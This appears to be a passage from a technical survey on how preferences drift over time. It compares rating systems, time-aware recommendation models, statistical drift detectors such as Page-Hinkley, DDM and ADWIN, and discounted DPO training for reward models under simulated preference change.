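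*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) notes that if a model treats skills as static, with no drift term, its uncertainty eventually becomes so small that new results can hardly change its estimates. To prevent this, Glicko adds variance in proportion to the time since a player's last update, while the programming contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder add a fixed amount each time someone competes. For preference data, adding variance with elapsed time is better if raters change their minds because of events in the world, and adding it with each comparison is better if the act of judging answers changes their minds.

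Filters like Glicko also don't use later games to reassess earlier ones. Suppose two newcomers play only each other, and one of them then beats several established players. The other newcomer's rating should rise too, but a system that updates only the participants in each game leaves it unchanged. Coulom designed *Whole-History Rating* to correct this by fitting every player's ratings over time at once. In this model, the difference between a player's ratings on two dates has a variance proportional to the time between them. Coulom tuned six methods on 726,648 games from an online Go server and then used them to predict the winners of 2.3 million later games.

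| Method | Past games used | Allows for change | Winners predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | Summary only | Yes | 55.12% |
| Glicko | Summary only | Yes | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | Summary only | Yes | 55.54% |
| Static Bradley-Terry | All | No | 55.67% |
| Decayed history | All, with falling weights | Yes | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | All | Yes | 55.79% |

The differences are small, partly because the server matched players of similar strength. Whole-History Rating beat decayed history by 0.095 points, just above Coulom's 95% confidence threshold of 0.091. More surprisingly, the static model, which ignored all change over seven years, did better than three methods that allowed for change but kept only a summary of the past. The drift variance that predicted best was very low, although many beginners on the server improved a great deal. Coulom's explanation is that experienced players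 probably outnumbered them. The model applies one drift variance to everybody, so it can treat a fast-changing minority as nearly stable. A preference model with one drift variance for all raters would have the same weakness.

Microsoft's TrueSkill, built to match players on Xbox Live, is another filter. *TrueSkill Through Time* (Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues, 2008) turned it into a smoother and applied it to 3.5 million chess games played by about 206,000 people between 1850 and 2006. The smoother passes information forwards and backwards through the years until the estimates stop changing. The data fitted best with a yearly drift of about 60 rating points, enough to raise a player's chance of outperforming a former equal from 50% to about 53.5%. Models that kept skill fixed or treated each year's skill as unconnected to the others fitted worse. Uncertainty about Bobby Fischer's skill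 grew during his twenty years away from competition after 1972, and his 1992 rematch with Boris Spassky reduced it for the earlier years too.

Dangauthier and colleagues also discuss an objection by Rod Edwards, who built a rating system for nineteenth-century chess. If two equal players learn of the same breakthrough in chess theory and play only each other, their results do not change, and no rating system can detect the improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that ratings may reveal some of the improvement when there are more players and knowledge spreads unevenly among them. The objection applies equally to reward models when raters become more demanding of every answer.

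Ties may supply some of the missing information. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) develops a dynamic rating system in which the chance of a draw can depend on the players' strength, and demonstrates it on correspondence chess. A similar model of Chatbot Arena could use the "both are bad" votes.

### Kernel and spectral estimates

*Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) assumes only that the probability of one option beating another changes smoothly over time, rather than making the strong assumption that preferences follow a random walk. To estimate the scores on a given date, the method weights every comparison using a bell-shaped curve known as a kernel, so that comparisons closer to that date count more. It then fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted comparisons and ranks the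 options by score. Repeating this for every date produces a path of scores over time.

The width of the curve, called the bandwidth, plays the same role as the length of a window. Bong and colleagues choose it by leaving out one comparison at a time and checking how well the rest predict it. A separate fit for each week fails whenever a team has lost all its games that week, because the team's best-fitting score is then minus infinity. Using data from nearby dates also solves this problem.

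Bong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 50 teams, 50 dates and one game between each pair on each date. Its rankings were off by 2.3 places on average, compared with 3.8 for separate fits at each date. When the simulated results did not follow a Bradley-Terry model, the average errors were 5.5 and 10.7 places, respectively. They also ranked American football teams from 2011 to 2015. In each season, between six and ten of their top ten teams were also in the top ten of a published Elo ranking that accounts for margins of victory. This agreement is reassuring, but we cannot tell from it which method was closer to the teams' true strength, because the Elo ranking is also an estimate.

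In *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) replace the model-fitting step with a faster calculation. The calculation models a marker that moves from option to option. From option *i*, it moves to option *j* with a probability proportional to the kernel-weighted share of comparisons in which *j* beat *i*. An option's score is the fraction of time the marker spends on it in the long run, and the marker spends most of its time on the options that win most. If the only options are the blunt and gentle answers, and the blunt one has a weighted share of 42%, the marker spends 42% of its time there. Linear algebra gives these fractions directly, and a new comparison requires only a small correction to them.

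For *n* options with at least *M* comparisons per pair and a bandwidth *h*, Tian and colleagues prove that the relative error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{nMh}}+h^2$$

The first term comes from noise and the second from drift. The drift term grows with the square of the bandwidth, whereas lag in the window calculation grew in proportion to the window's length. A kernel centred on a past date uses data from both sides, so the errors from steady drift before and after that date largely cancel, leaving only the error from changes in the drift's speed. This advantage disappears at the end of the record, where all the data lie on one side. The theorem covers dates inside the period, but a learner that needs today's preference must always estimate at the end of it.

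Tian and colleagues' main practical test was to predict the winners of professional basketball games using only earlier games. They started with seven seasons of results and predicted the next three seasons, updating the scores as games were played. With a bandwidth of one season, their method picked 63.8% of winners, against 63.6% for both a published Elo rating and the kernel method of Bong and colleagues. The lead over Elo is weak evidence that their method forecasts better, because it amounts to about ten games in 3,690 and the bandwidth was the best of four tried on those same games. Their method beat the static version of the same calculation by much more, 4.6 percentage points or about 170 games. Allowing for change clearly helped on these games, but the choice among methods that allow for it made little difference.

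### Goals inferred from actions, and language-model feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning extends the idea from stated comparisons to behaviour. It infers a reward function from what a person does, usually by assuming that the person chooses actions with higher expected reward more often. In the simplest version, the reward for an action *a* in a situation *s* is a weighted sum of features, and the weights *w_t* can follow a random walk just as a score can:

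$$P(a\mid s,t)\propto \exp\big(w_t^{\top}\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

For someone who orders food through an assistant, φ might record how healthy, tasty and cheap each meal is. An analyst could then filter or smooth the weight on health from month to month.

Most behaviour involves planning, which makes the problem harder. Someone may walk past a café because a better one is around the corner, so fitting the model requires computing the value of later steps for every candidate set of goals. It also requires an assumption about whether people foresee changes in their own goals. An incomplete description of the situation can also make stable goals appear to change. A person who stops looking for food after lunch values food as much as before, but if the features leave out hunger, the fitted weight on eating will be lower in the afternoon.

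Chatbot raters usually see a given answer only a few times, whereas a chess player may play hundreds of rated games, so there is no long series of results from which to estimate how an answer's rating changes over time. A state-space model would have to model drift in something that recurs, such as the weight that raters place on gentleness. Son and colleagues' non-stationary DPO avoids the problem by training one model for the latest date, which is enough for deployment but doesn't show how preferences changed.

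Ranking whole chatbots is closer to ranking players, because each chatbot takes part in many comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents TrueSkill's formulas for this purpose. The formulas treat a model's skill as fixed but unknown, and every update reduces the variance of the skill estimate. That is reasonable for a frozen model judged by people whose standards don't change. If voters' tastes shift, the rating of a model with thousands of votes will adjust much more slowly than a new model's rating.

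A random walk is the wrong model for preferences that recur. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* divides the week into 35 periods and trains a neural network to produce preference weights for each. In its data from New York, people visited offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings and bars in the evenings. A filter would have to relearn this pattern each day, while a model that takes the time of the week as an input can predict it. The language model is used separately, to generate simulated interactions so that the system does not start with too little data.

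### The Netflix ratings

The film rental company Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a public competition, from about 480,000 customers on 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren (2009) modelled them in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*. The aim was to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer *u* would give a film *i* on day *t*. Apart from a further term for which films the customer had chosen to rate, the prediction is

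$$\hat r_{ui}(t)=\mu+b_i(t)+b_u(t)+q_i^{\top}p_u(t)$$

The constant μ is the average of all ratings. The film term *b_i*(*t*) is how far a film's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and it can take a new value about every ten weeks. The customer term *b_u*(*t*) is how generously a customer rates. It combines a gradual trend with a separate adjustment for each day the customer rated anything. The last term measures the match between the film's characteristics, which Koren holds fixed, and the customer's tastes, which can change.

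Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, a typical error in stars that gives extra weight to large misses. With 200 taste factors, letting the terms vary with time reduced this error from 0.8911 to 0.8799. Netflix's own system scored 0.9514, and a later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* gives the score of the competition's winning entry as 0.8554. Koren's gain is about 12% of the difference between those two scores, and Koren's algorithms played a central part in the winning entry.

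In a simpler model without the matching term, about two thirds of the total gain came from effects that lasted a single day. The model's error was 0.9799 with fixed terms, 0.9771 once film popularity could change, 0.9731 with gradual trends in customers' generosity, and 0.9605 with the one-day adjustments. Koren suggests that the one-day effects might reflect a customer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another household member using the account. None of these is a lasting change in what a customer values, and modelling them helped largely because it kept them out of the estimates of lasting tastes.

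Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight. Predictions improved as the discount became milder and were best with no discount, even though customers' tastes changed. Each customer had supplied few ratings, and even those that might no longer reflect the customer's tastes helped to show which films appeal to the same people. The window calculation led to the opposite conclusion because it concerned a single pair of answers with plenty of new votes each month.

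In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films they would like. Customers might have begun to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had changed the star labels. Finally, less discerning new customers might have joined. But customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also raised their scores, so newcomers could not account for the jump.

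To examine the other two explanations, Koren split the fitted model's predictions into the part due to matching and the part due to general levels. The matching part rose steadily from early 2004, which suggests that recommendations improved. The general part jumped once, at the same time as the raw average, which suggests that people changed how they used the scale. Koren concluded that something besides better matching had happened, and that identifying it might require information from outside the ratings.

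The split is informative, but the ratings don't fully support its labels. A rise in the matching part means that customers were rating films that were closer to their estimated tastes. Better recommendations would produce this rise, but so would recommendations that gradually shifted customers' tastes toward the films on offer. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Netflix's recommendations led to 60% of its rentals.

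### Fit and cause

Accurate forecasts of later comparisons are good evidence that a record contains lasting change. In the basketball data, a model with fixed strengths did clearly worse, and the gap of about 170 games is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Forecasts are a less sensitive check on the estimated path of the scores. In the first simulation by Bong and colleagues, the smoothed rankings were much closer to the truth than the separate fits, yet both methods mispredicted 37% of the held-out comparisons. When options are closely matched, a single vote is still mostly uncertain even if the scores are known exactly.

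Neither kind of accuracy shows what caused the scores to change. The likelihood of a record under a dynamic Bradley-Terry model depends only on the scores at each date, so two causes that would produce the same scores fit equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimated scores more precise but would not help distinguish between those causes.

If a model leaves out something that affects results, the effect can appear in the scores as a difference in skill. Dangauthier and colleagues' basic model assumed that all players were equally good at forcing draws, and it gave Spassky a higher skill than a second model in which that ability could vary. Spassky had become better at forcing draws after 1975, and the basic model's estimate of his general skill included this improvement. Tian and colleagues mention that their model omits injuries and referees, which also influence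 basketball results. A team whose best player is hurt will appear to decline, although everyone else plays as well as before.

Adding terms to a model helps when the record contains the relevant information. Koren could reject new customers as the explanation because each rating had a customer number and a date. A preference record with rater identities and instruction versions would allow similar checks, provided that the two did not always change together. If a company replaces all its raters in the same week that it rewrites their instructions, a model with a separate term for each still cannot determine how much of the resulting jump each change caused.

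## Statistical tests for drift in incoming feedback

Analysts usually fit a time-varying model to a complete record, but a developer also needs to notice drift while judgments are still arriving. A drift detector tracks a statistic of the incoming data and raises an alarm when it changes more than chance would readily explain. A more sensitive detector reacts sooner but raises more false alarms. The choice of statistic also helps narrow down the possible causes of a change.

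### What a developer can monitor

The most direct statistic is how often the reward model mispredicts raters' labels on new comparisons. This error rate rises when raters' judgments move away from the ones the model learned from, but also when the comparisons become harder. As *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out, detectors based on error rates need true labels, which are costly. A developer who monitors a reward model this way has to keep paying raters after training.

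Monitoring label rates, such as the share of votes for the blunt answer, requires no reward model, but a change in the models being compared can mask a change in voters' standards. Chen and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena became considerably harsher between May 2023 and August 2024, with the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of unchanged models rising by 17.8 percentage points. The share over all votes rose only from 19.4% to 20.6%, because much better models had joined the site.

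Agreement between labellers can reveal a change in their accuracy without any true labels. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the rate at which two labellers agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If labeller *i* is right with probability *p_i*, and mistakes are independent, this difference equals (2*p_i* − 1)(2*p_j* − 1). Suppose that each pair among three labellers agrees on 68% of items. Each difference is then 0.36, so if the labellers do better than chance, each must be right 80% of the time. If the third labeller's agreement with the other two later drops to 56%, while those two still agree on 68%, the third labeller's accuracy has fallen to 60%. The paper's method compares estimates from windows of different lengths to decide how much past data to use.

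For preferences, "accuracy" in this calculation means closeness to the other raters' shared view, so a careless rater looks the same as one who has sincerely changed their mind. Agreement is also a poor measure of changes that all raters share. In the running example, two randomly chosen raters agree 52.0% of the time when 60% of raters prefer the blunt answer, and 51.3% of the time when 42% do.

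The developer can also show raters items they have already judged. Of the four methods, only this one directly measures a change in one person's answers. It needs a baseline rate of changed answers, since Keswani and colleagues' participants changed 6–20% of their answers to repeated questions.

### Comparing two months

Suppose that the share preferring the blunt answer falls overnight from 60% to 42%. The developer compares the month before with the month after, with 100 comparisons in each. The usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

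$$z=\frac{0.60-0.42}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.60\times 0.40}{100}+\dfrac{0.42\times 0.58}{100}}}\approx 2.6$$

If nothing had changed, *z* would be more than 1.96 from zero only 5% of the time, so a developer using that threshold would conclude that the preference had drifted. Because the monthly totals vary by chance, though, the test would miss a fall of this size about one time in four.

Gradual drift is much harder to detect. If the share falls by 1.5 points a month, comparing neighbouring months gives a *z* of about 0.2. *z* reaches about 2.1 only when the months are about ten apart, with shares of 60% and 45%. A developer who compares each month only with the previous one will probably never notice the drift. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, describes a better method, in which a recent window slides forward while a reference window stays in place until there is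 an alarm.

Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year without drift. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold for *z* to about 2.9. The sudden fall, with an expected *z* of 2.6, would then usually go undetected. A developer who tests after every vote and plans to continue indefinitely has no fixed number of tests to divide by, but can use sequential tests, which have thresholds designed for continuous monitoring. Their designers describe them by the average time between false alarms and the average delay before a real change triggers an alarm.

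All these calculations assume that votes are independent. Chen and colleagues estimated the standard error of their main trend as 0.18 points a month when they allowed for shocks that affected all votes in a week, and 0.07 when they did not. A detector that ignores such shocks will raise too many false alarms, especially on a busy site, where ordinary sampling noise is small.

### The Page-Hinkley test

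The Page-Hinkley test adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. To detect a rise in votes for the gentle answer, let *x_i* be 1 if vote *i* favours it and 0 otherwise, and let *x̄_i* be the average of all votes so far. The statistic and the alarm rule are

$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(x_i-\bar x_i-\delta\right),\qquad \text{alarm when}\quad m_t-\min_{i\le t} m_i>\lambda$$

The allowance δ makes the sum tend to fall while nothing changes. After a real increase, the sum climbs, and the test raises an alarm once the sum is λ above its lowest point. The developer then resets the sum and the average, investigates, and may retrain the model. A second copy of the test with the signs reversed detects decreases.

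CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default, and waits for at least 30 observations. Suppose the sudden fall comes after a year of 1,200 votes, 60% of them for the blunt answer. The gentle share jumps from 40% to 58%, and each new vote at first adds about 0.175 to the sum on average. The alarm comes after about 320 votes, or just over three months.

A test designed for a change of this size detects it faster. MOA recommends an allowance of half the change to be detected, here δ = 0.09. With λ = 6.9, the test detects the change after about 70 votes on average and raises a false alarm about once every 3,000 votes. These settings detect gradual drift poorly, because the allowance cancels all of the average increase during the first six months.

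This version is nearly identical to the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test for a known change from 60% to 42%. In CUSUM, each vote adds the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. A gentle vote adds ln(0.58/0.40) ≈ 0.37, a blunt one subtracts about 0.36, and the total never goes below zero. TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection* cites proofs that no procedure with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting the change. This result is useful when the change is known in advance, as when a factory knows what a faulty machine produces, but a developer rarely knows where preferences will move.

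### The drift detection method

The drift detection method (DDM) monitors a model's errors. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues start from the expectation that a model's error rate will fall as it learns from an unchanging source. After *i* examples with an error rate *p_i*, the standard deviation is *s_i* = √(*p_i*(1−*p_i*)/*i*). DDM remembers the values *p*_min and *s*_min from the moment when *p_i* + *s_i* was lowest, and has two thresholds:

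$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}\qquad\qquad \text{drift: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

At the warning level, DDM starts storing new examples. At the drift level, it discards the model and trains a new one on the stored examples. If the error drops back before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

A reward model that always ranks the blunt answer first has an error of 40% before the sudden fall and 58% afterwards. If the fall follows a stable year, DDM issues its warning about 110 votes after the fall and its drift alarm after about 230, leaving only about 120 votes for training the replacement. After five stable years, the alarm would take about 460 votes, because DDM averages the errors over all votes since the last change. MOA criticises the method for this slowness.

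### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids that dependence on the length of the record. It keeps a window of recent observations and lets it grow while nothing changes. After each new observation, it looks for a way to split the window into an older part with *n*₀ observations and a newer part with *n*₁ whose averages differ too much. In the original form of the test, "too much" means

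$$\left|\hat\mu_0-\hat\mu_1\right|\ge\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\alpha}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}$$

where α limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. When ADWIN finds such a split, it drops the older part and continues with the newer one. The alarm therefore also decides which data to keep, whereas Page-Hinkley leaves that to the developer.

The threshold is strict because it corrects for testing many possible splits and holds for any distribution of data within a known range. With α = 0.05 and two months of 100 votes each, the averages would have to differ by 31 points to exceed it. ADWIN compares the new votes with the whole previous year's and needs about 210 new votes to detect the sudden fall. After five stable years it would still need about 210, less than half as many as DDM would.

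| Detector | Settings | Delay after a sudden fall | Delay in a gradual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | δ = 0.005, λ = 50 | 320 votes | 9 months |
| DDM | 3 standard deviations | 230 votes | 9 months |
| ADWIN | α = 0.05 | 210 votes | 11–12 months |

The figures in the table assume a stable year before the change and ignore chance variation. They can't be used to rank the detectors, because the three settings have different false-alarm rates. All three are slow to detect the gradual fall. By the time ADWIN reacts, the share for the blunt answer has fallen to about 43%, but the roughly seven months of votes it keeps still average about 48%.

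### New prompts, a new policy or new judgments

An alarm on reward-model error may be caused by new prompts or a new policy (the language model that writes the answers) rather than by a change in the raters. Suppose a reward model errs on 10% of easy pairs, where one answer is plainly better, and on 40% of close ones. If an improved policy writes two good answers more often, so that close pairs go from 50% to 80% of the total, the error rises from 25% to 34% even though the raters' judgments haven't changed.

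The developer can distinguish these explanations by re-labelling a fixed set of old pairs. This set contains several hundred labelled pairs that the reward model never trains on. After an alarm, current raters judge these pairs again, mixed in with their ordinary work. If the model's error on these pairs has not risen, changed judgments are an unlikely explanation, and the developer probably needs labels for the new kinds of prompts and answers. If the error has risen, the judgments have changed. With 500 pairs, a rise from 25% to 34% gives a *z* of about 3.1.

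The developer should compare error rates rather than count flipped labels. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a second set of similar raters would contradict about 27% of the old labels even without drift. Re-labelling also cannot show why judgments changed, because new raters or new instructions would affect the labels on old pairs too.

Chen and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea on Chatbot Arena, where the models in a pair stayed the same but visitors kept writing new prompts. For 17 of 18 unchanged models that were judged often, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. For each model, Chen and colleagues then estimated monthly changes from pairs without it and subtracted them from its results. The average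 trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, so most of the change was common to all the models. They note that fixed prompts and answers would be a stricter reference. Their analysis is a regression on data already collected, so it doesn't show how quickly a detector would have raised an alarm.

### Annotators who become less reliable

Some drift happens within a single working session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but it fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first 100 images and the second 100 for 18 workers. Nine of them had passed the attention checks, easy questions meant to catch careless workers.

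The individual records differ considerably. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then declined sharply. Another dropped to about 15% accuracy around images 100 to 120 and then recovered fully, a dip that a comparison of monthly averages would miss.

Mou and colleagues chose the 18 workers with a simple cut-off, not a drift detector or a significance test. If every worker had average accuracy throughout, chance would produce only one or two drops in accuracy that large, so most of the 18 are probably real. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images are an unlikely explanation. But the drops affected only 0.7% of workers, and they could be seen only because every image had a correct answer. In a preference record, the signs of a tired rater would be less agreement with others or inconsistent answers to repeated items.

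In the same paper, Mou and colleagues train a system that decides whether to classify an image itself or hand it to a human expert whose accuracy varies. When they replayed the real answers of three of these workers, a version that took time into account was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points more accurate than one that did not, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from having learned each worker's typical pattern in advance. In the simulated tests, withholding all feedback about the worker's recent answers reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for planning for predictable fatigue than for detecting unexpected drift.

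### Anomalous voters in Chatbot Arena

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, so its operators also need to find people who vote carelessly or try to manipulate the ranking. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares each voter's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. A vote is coded as 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first does. The p-value of a new vote is the share of votes on that pair, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new vote. If 9 of 99 earlier votes favored the second model, another vote for it has a p-value of (1+9)/(1+99) = 0.10.

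After *j* votes, the test combines the p-values into

$$M_j=-2\sum_{i=1}^{j}\ln p_i$$

and flags the voter if *M_j* exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2*j* degrees of freedom. It checks at five randomly chosen points in the first 100 votes, so that nobody can time their behaviour to avoid it, and divides the permitted false-alarm rate by five. With a rate of 10%, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. Eight votes with a p-value of 0.10 and two with a p-value of 1 give 36.8, enough for a flag. As written, the formula is one-sided, because a vote for the first model always has a p-value of 1.

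Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 voters they had identified by hand as anomalous, such as people who typed "hi" 100 times, and on 25 normal voters. At the 10% setting, it flagged 13 of the anomalous voters (52%) and one normal voter. The anomalous voters it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. The 90% "true positive rate" they report is the share of flags that were correct, not the share of anomalous voters caught. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar platform for answers to scientific questions, uses the same test.

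The test is meant to detect unusual people, not change over time. If public opinion moved, ordinary newcomers would look anomalous compared with the votes accumulated in earlier years, and an operator who removed them would be deleting the evidence of drift.

### What standard drift benchmarks leave open

Most evidence that drift detectors work comes from data other than human preference feedback. *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) lists the real datasets that researchers commonly use, which cover weather, electricity prices, forest types, outdoor objects, coloured buildings, internet use and chess. None consists of raters' comparisons of answers. *Counterfactual Reward Model Training for Bias Mitigation in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Mathew and Harshit, 2025) presents a drift-aware method for RLHF, but tests it on labels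 of true and fake news, with artificial drift added.

Gama and colleagues' tests of DDM are encouraging but limited. In six of their eight artificial datasets, each change reverses every label, so an accurate model is suddenly wrong almost everywhere. On one of these, DDM reduced a neural network's final error from 48.9% to 1.9%. On the dataset with gradual drift, it reduced the error only from 23.3% to 22.5%. A shift from 60% to 42% among raters who already disagree is a much weaker signal than a complete reversal.

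They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales. A model trained on all the earlier data had an error of 18.7% in predicting price movements on the last day, compared with 10.4% for one trained with DDM. That matched the best result from an extensive search over different training periods. DDM also raised no alarms on census data from a single point in time, where no drift should exist. But Gama and colleagues say they do not know when the electricity market drifted, or whether it did, so the lower error shows that DDM chose useful training data but does not show whether each alarm corresponded to a real change. Wares, Isaacs and Elyan (2019) list the lack of established datasets as a problem in evaluating drift detectors.

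Whether an electricity price rose is also a matter of fact, so when a model starts predicting it badly, retraining on recent data is usually the right response. Retraining is not usually right for a reward model whose raters have just received confusing new instructions. A better test of detectors for human feedback would use feedback collected before and after a developer deliberately changed the instructions on a known date. It would show both how long a detector took to raise the alarm and whether re-labelling old pairs led to the right explanation.

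## Language-model experiments with simulated preference drift

Real feedback rarely comes with a record of when and why people's preferences changed. Researchers who test methods on language models therefore often simulate the drift, for example by labelling early comparisons with one set of preferences and later comparisons with another. They then know exactly when the preferences changed and by how much. This lets them check whether a model has learned the newest preferences, which they assume are the right ones to learn.

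### The NS-DPO loss

NS-DPO, which Son and colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, multiplies each comparison's term in the DPO loss by a power of the forgetting factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}}=-\sum_{i}\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^i|x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^i|x^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^i|x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^i|x^i)}\right)$$

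Here *T* is the present time step and *t_i* is the step at which the rater judged pair *i*. The other symbols are as in the DPO loss. A pair from the latest step, *T*−1, has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95 and *T* = 101, a pair from step 81 has a weight of 0.38, one from step 51 has 0.08, and one from step 1 has 0.006. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. The method needs a date for every comparison but takes no more computation than DPO.

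The weighting reduces the influence of outdated pairs in DPO. A pair's influence on the next training step is proportional to its weight times the probability that the model assigns to the opposite choice. Suppose the model has partly learned a new preference and gives it a probability of 80%. Under unweighted DPO, an old pair that contradicts the new preference has four times the influence of a recent pair that agrees with it (0.8 against 0.2). With γ = 0.95, the old pair has less influence than the recent one if it is at least 28 steps older.

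### Forgetting factor or sliding window

Son and colleagues first used their synthetic test, which has 20 comparisons at each time step, 16 possible answers to each prompt, and preferences that stay fixed for the last third of the record. They measured reward accuracy, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks according to current preferences. Ordinary DPO had the lowest accuracy. NS-DPO stayed above 80% for forgetting factors from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes their theoretically recommended value of 0.94, so a developer would not need a precise estimate of the drift.

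They also tested a sliding-window version, SW-DPO, which ignores every pair older than *w* steps. With the best window, 33 steps, it reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training. A 10-step window reached a similar accuracy even more slowly, because it left only 200 pairs to learn from. Windows longer than 33 steps did worse because they included pairs from before the preferences had settled. Son and colleagues attribute NS-DPO's faster training to the older pairs, which it keeps at a low weight.

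They also conclude that NS-DPO is less sensitive to its forgetting factor than SW-DPO is to its window length. That is true for short memories, since a forgetting factor of 0.5 gives an effective memory of only two steps. For long memories, the two methods look similarly sensitive. NS-DPO becomes more like ordinary DPO when the factor exceeds 0.97, which gives an effective memory of 33 steps, and SW-DPO gets worse when its window exceeds 33.

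### Changes of country, reward model and priority

Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2023. They compared NS-DPO with DPO, IPO (a related method with a different loss) and tDPO (DPO with the time step written into each prompt).

One experiment simulates gradual drift in opinion using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions about global issues with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. It converts these shares into pairwise preferences, so if 60% of Americans gave one answer and 20% gave another, a simulated American rater prefers the more popular answer in 75% of comparisons between the two. The labels follow US opinion for the first third of the simulated period, then a mixture that moves steadily towards opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil, and finally that country's opinion alone. The dataset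 contains only answers whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the US and the other country.

For sudden drift, they took 10,000 pairs of answers from a dataset called UltraFeedback and used two existing reward models as raters. PairRM labels every pair before step 51, 66 or 81, and ArmoRM labels the rest. A late switch leaves few pairs with current labels, but a forgetting factor of 0.95 gives those pairs most of the weight:

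| First step labelled by ArmoRM | Share of pairs with current labels | Their share of the weight in NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

Son and colleagues also varied the strength of the drift, from a dataset in which the two reward models disagree on half of the pairs to one in which they disagree on all of them.

Another 15,000 pairs contain prompts designed to test whether a chatbot is harmless. A helpful answer to a question about how to rob a shop may well be an unsafe one, and ArmoRM gives separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In one version, the labels switch from the helpfulness score to the safety score at a single step. In the other, they follow helpfulness for the first third of the record, shift gradually to safety over the middle third, and follow safety from then on. (The formula printed in the paper appears to swap the two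 weights in the middle third, which would make preferences jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again.)

### Results of the language-model experiments

On the country data, NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate and the methods that ignore time were about 55% accurate. Both figures are low for a task where guessing gives 50%. This may be partly because labels drawn at random from a country's opinions are hard to predict. Even a perfect model would mispredict about a quarter of the labels for a pair with a 75:25 split.

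Writing the time step into the prompt, as tDPO does, hardly helped. The model must learn how the preferred answer depends on that number and then apply this to step 101, which never occurs in training. NS-DPO avoids this difficulty because the developer specifies in advance that recent pairs matter more.

After a sudden switch, NS-DPO's lead over the other methods reached about 20 percentage points when the drift was strong and the switch came late. The gap depends on how many training labels are outdated. If the reward models disagree on 90% of pairs and the switch comes at step 81, 72% of the training labels contradict the current preferences, so DPO learns the old preferences. If they disagree on half of the pairs and the switch comes at step 51, only 25% of the labels are outdated, and DPO can treat them as noise. On the gradual shift from helpfulness to safety, NS-DPO outperformed DPO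 by more than 10 points.

Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO matched DPO but did not beat it on UltraFeedback when the preferred answer changed in 70% or fewer of the pairs. Keswani and colleagues' participants changed far fewer of their answers to repeated questions, at most 20%. A developer whose raters had changed their minds about a fifth of all comparisons might therefore gain nothing measurable from NS-DPO.

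NS-DPO also matched DPO when there was no drift, even though the discount put 93% of the weight on the newest half of the data. This suggests that the dataset had more pairs than the task needed. With scarcer data, discounting could hurt performance, as it did on Koren's Netflix ratings.

### Drift that is correct by construction

In all these experiments, the test labels come from the same source as the newest training labels, so NS-DPO succeeds by following the change, whatever its cause. The results are good evidence that discounting helps a model learn recent labels after a large change, but they cannot show that a developer should want the model to learn those labels.

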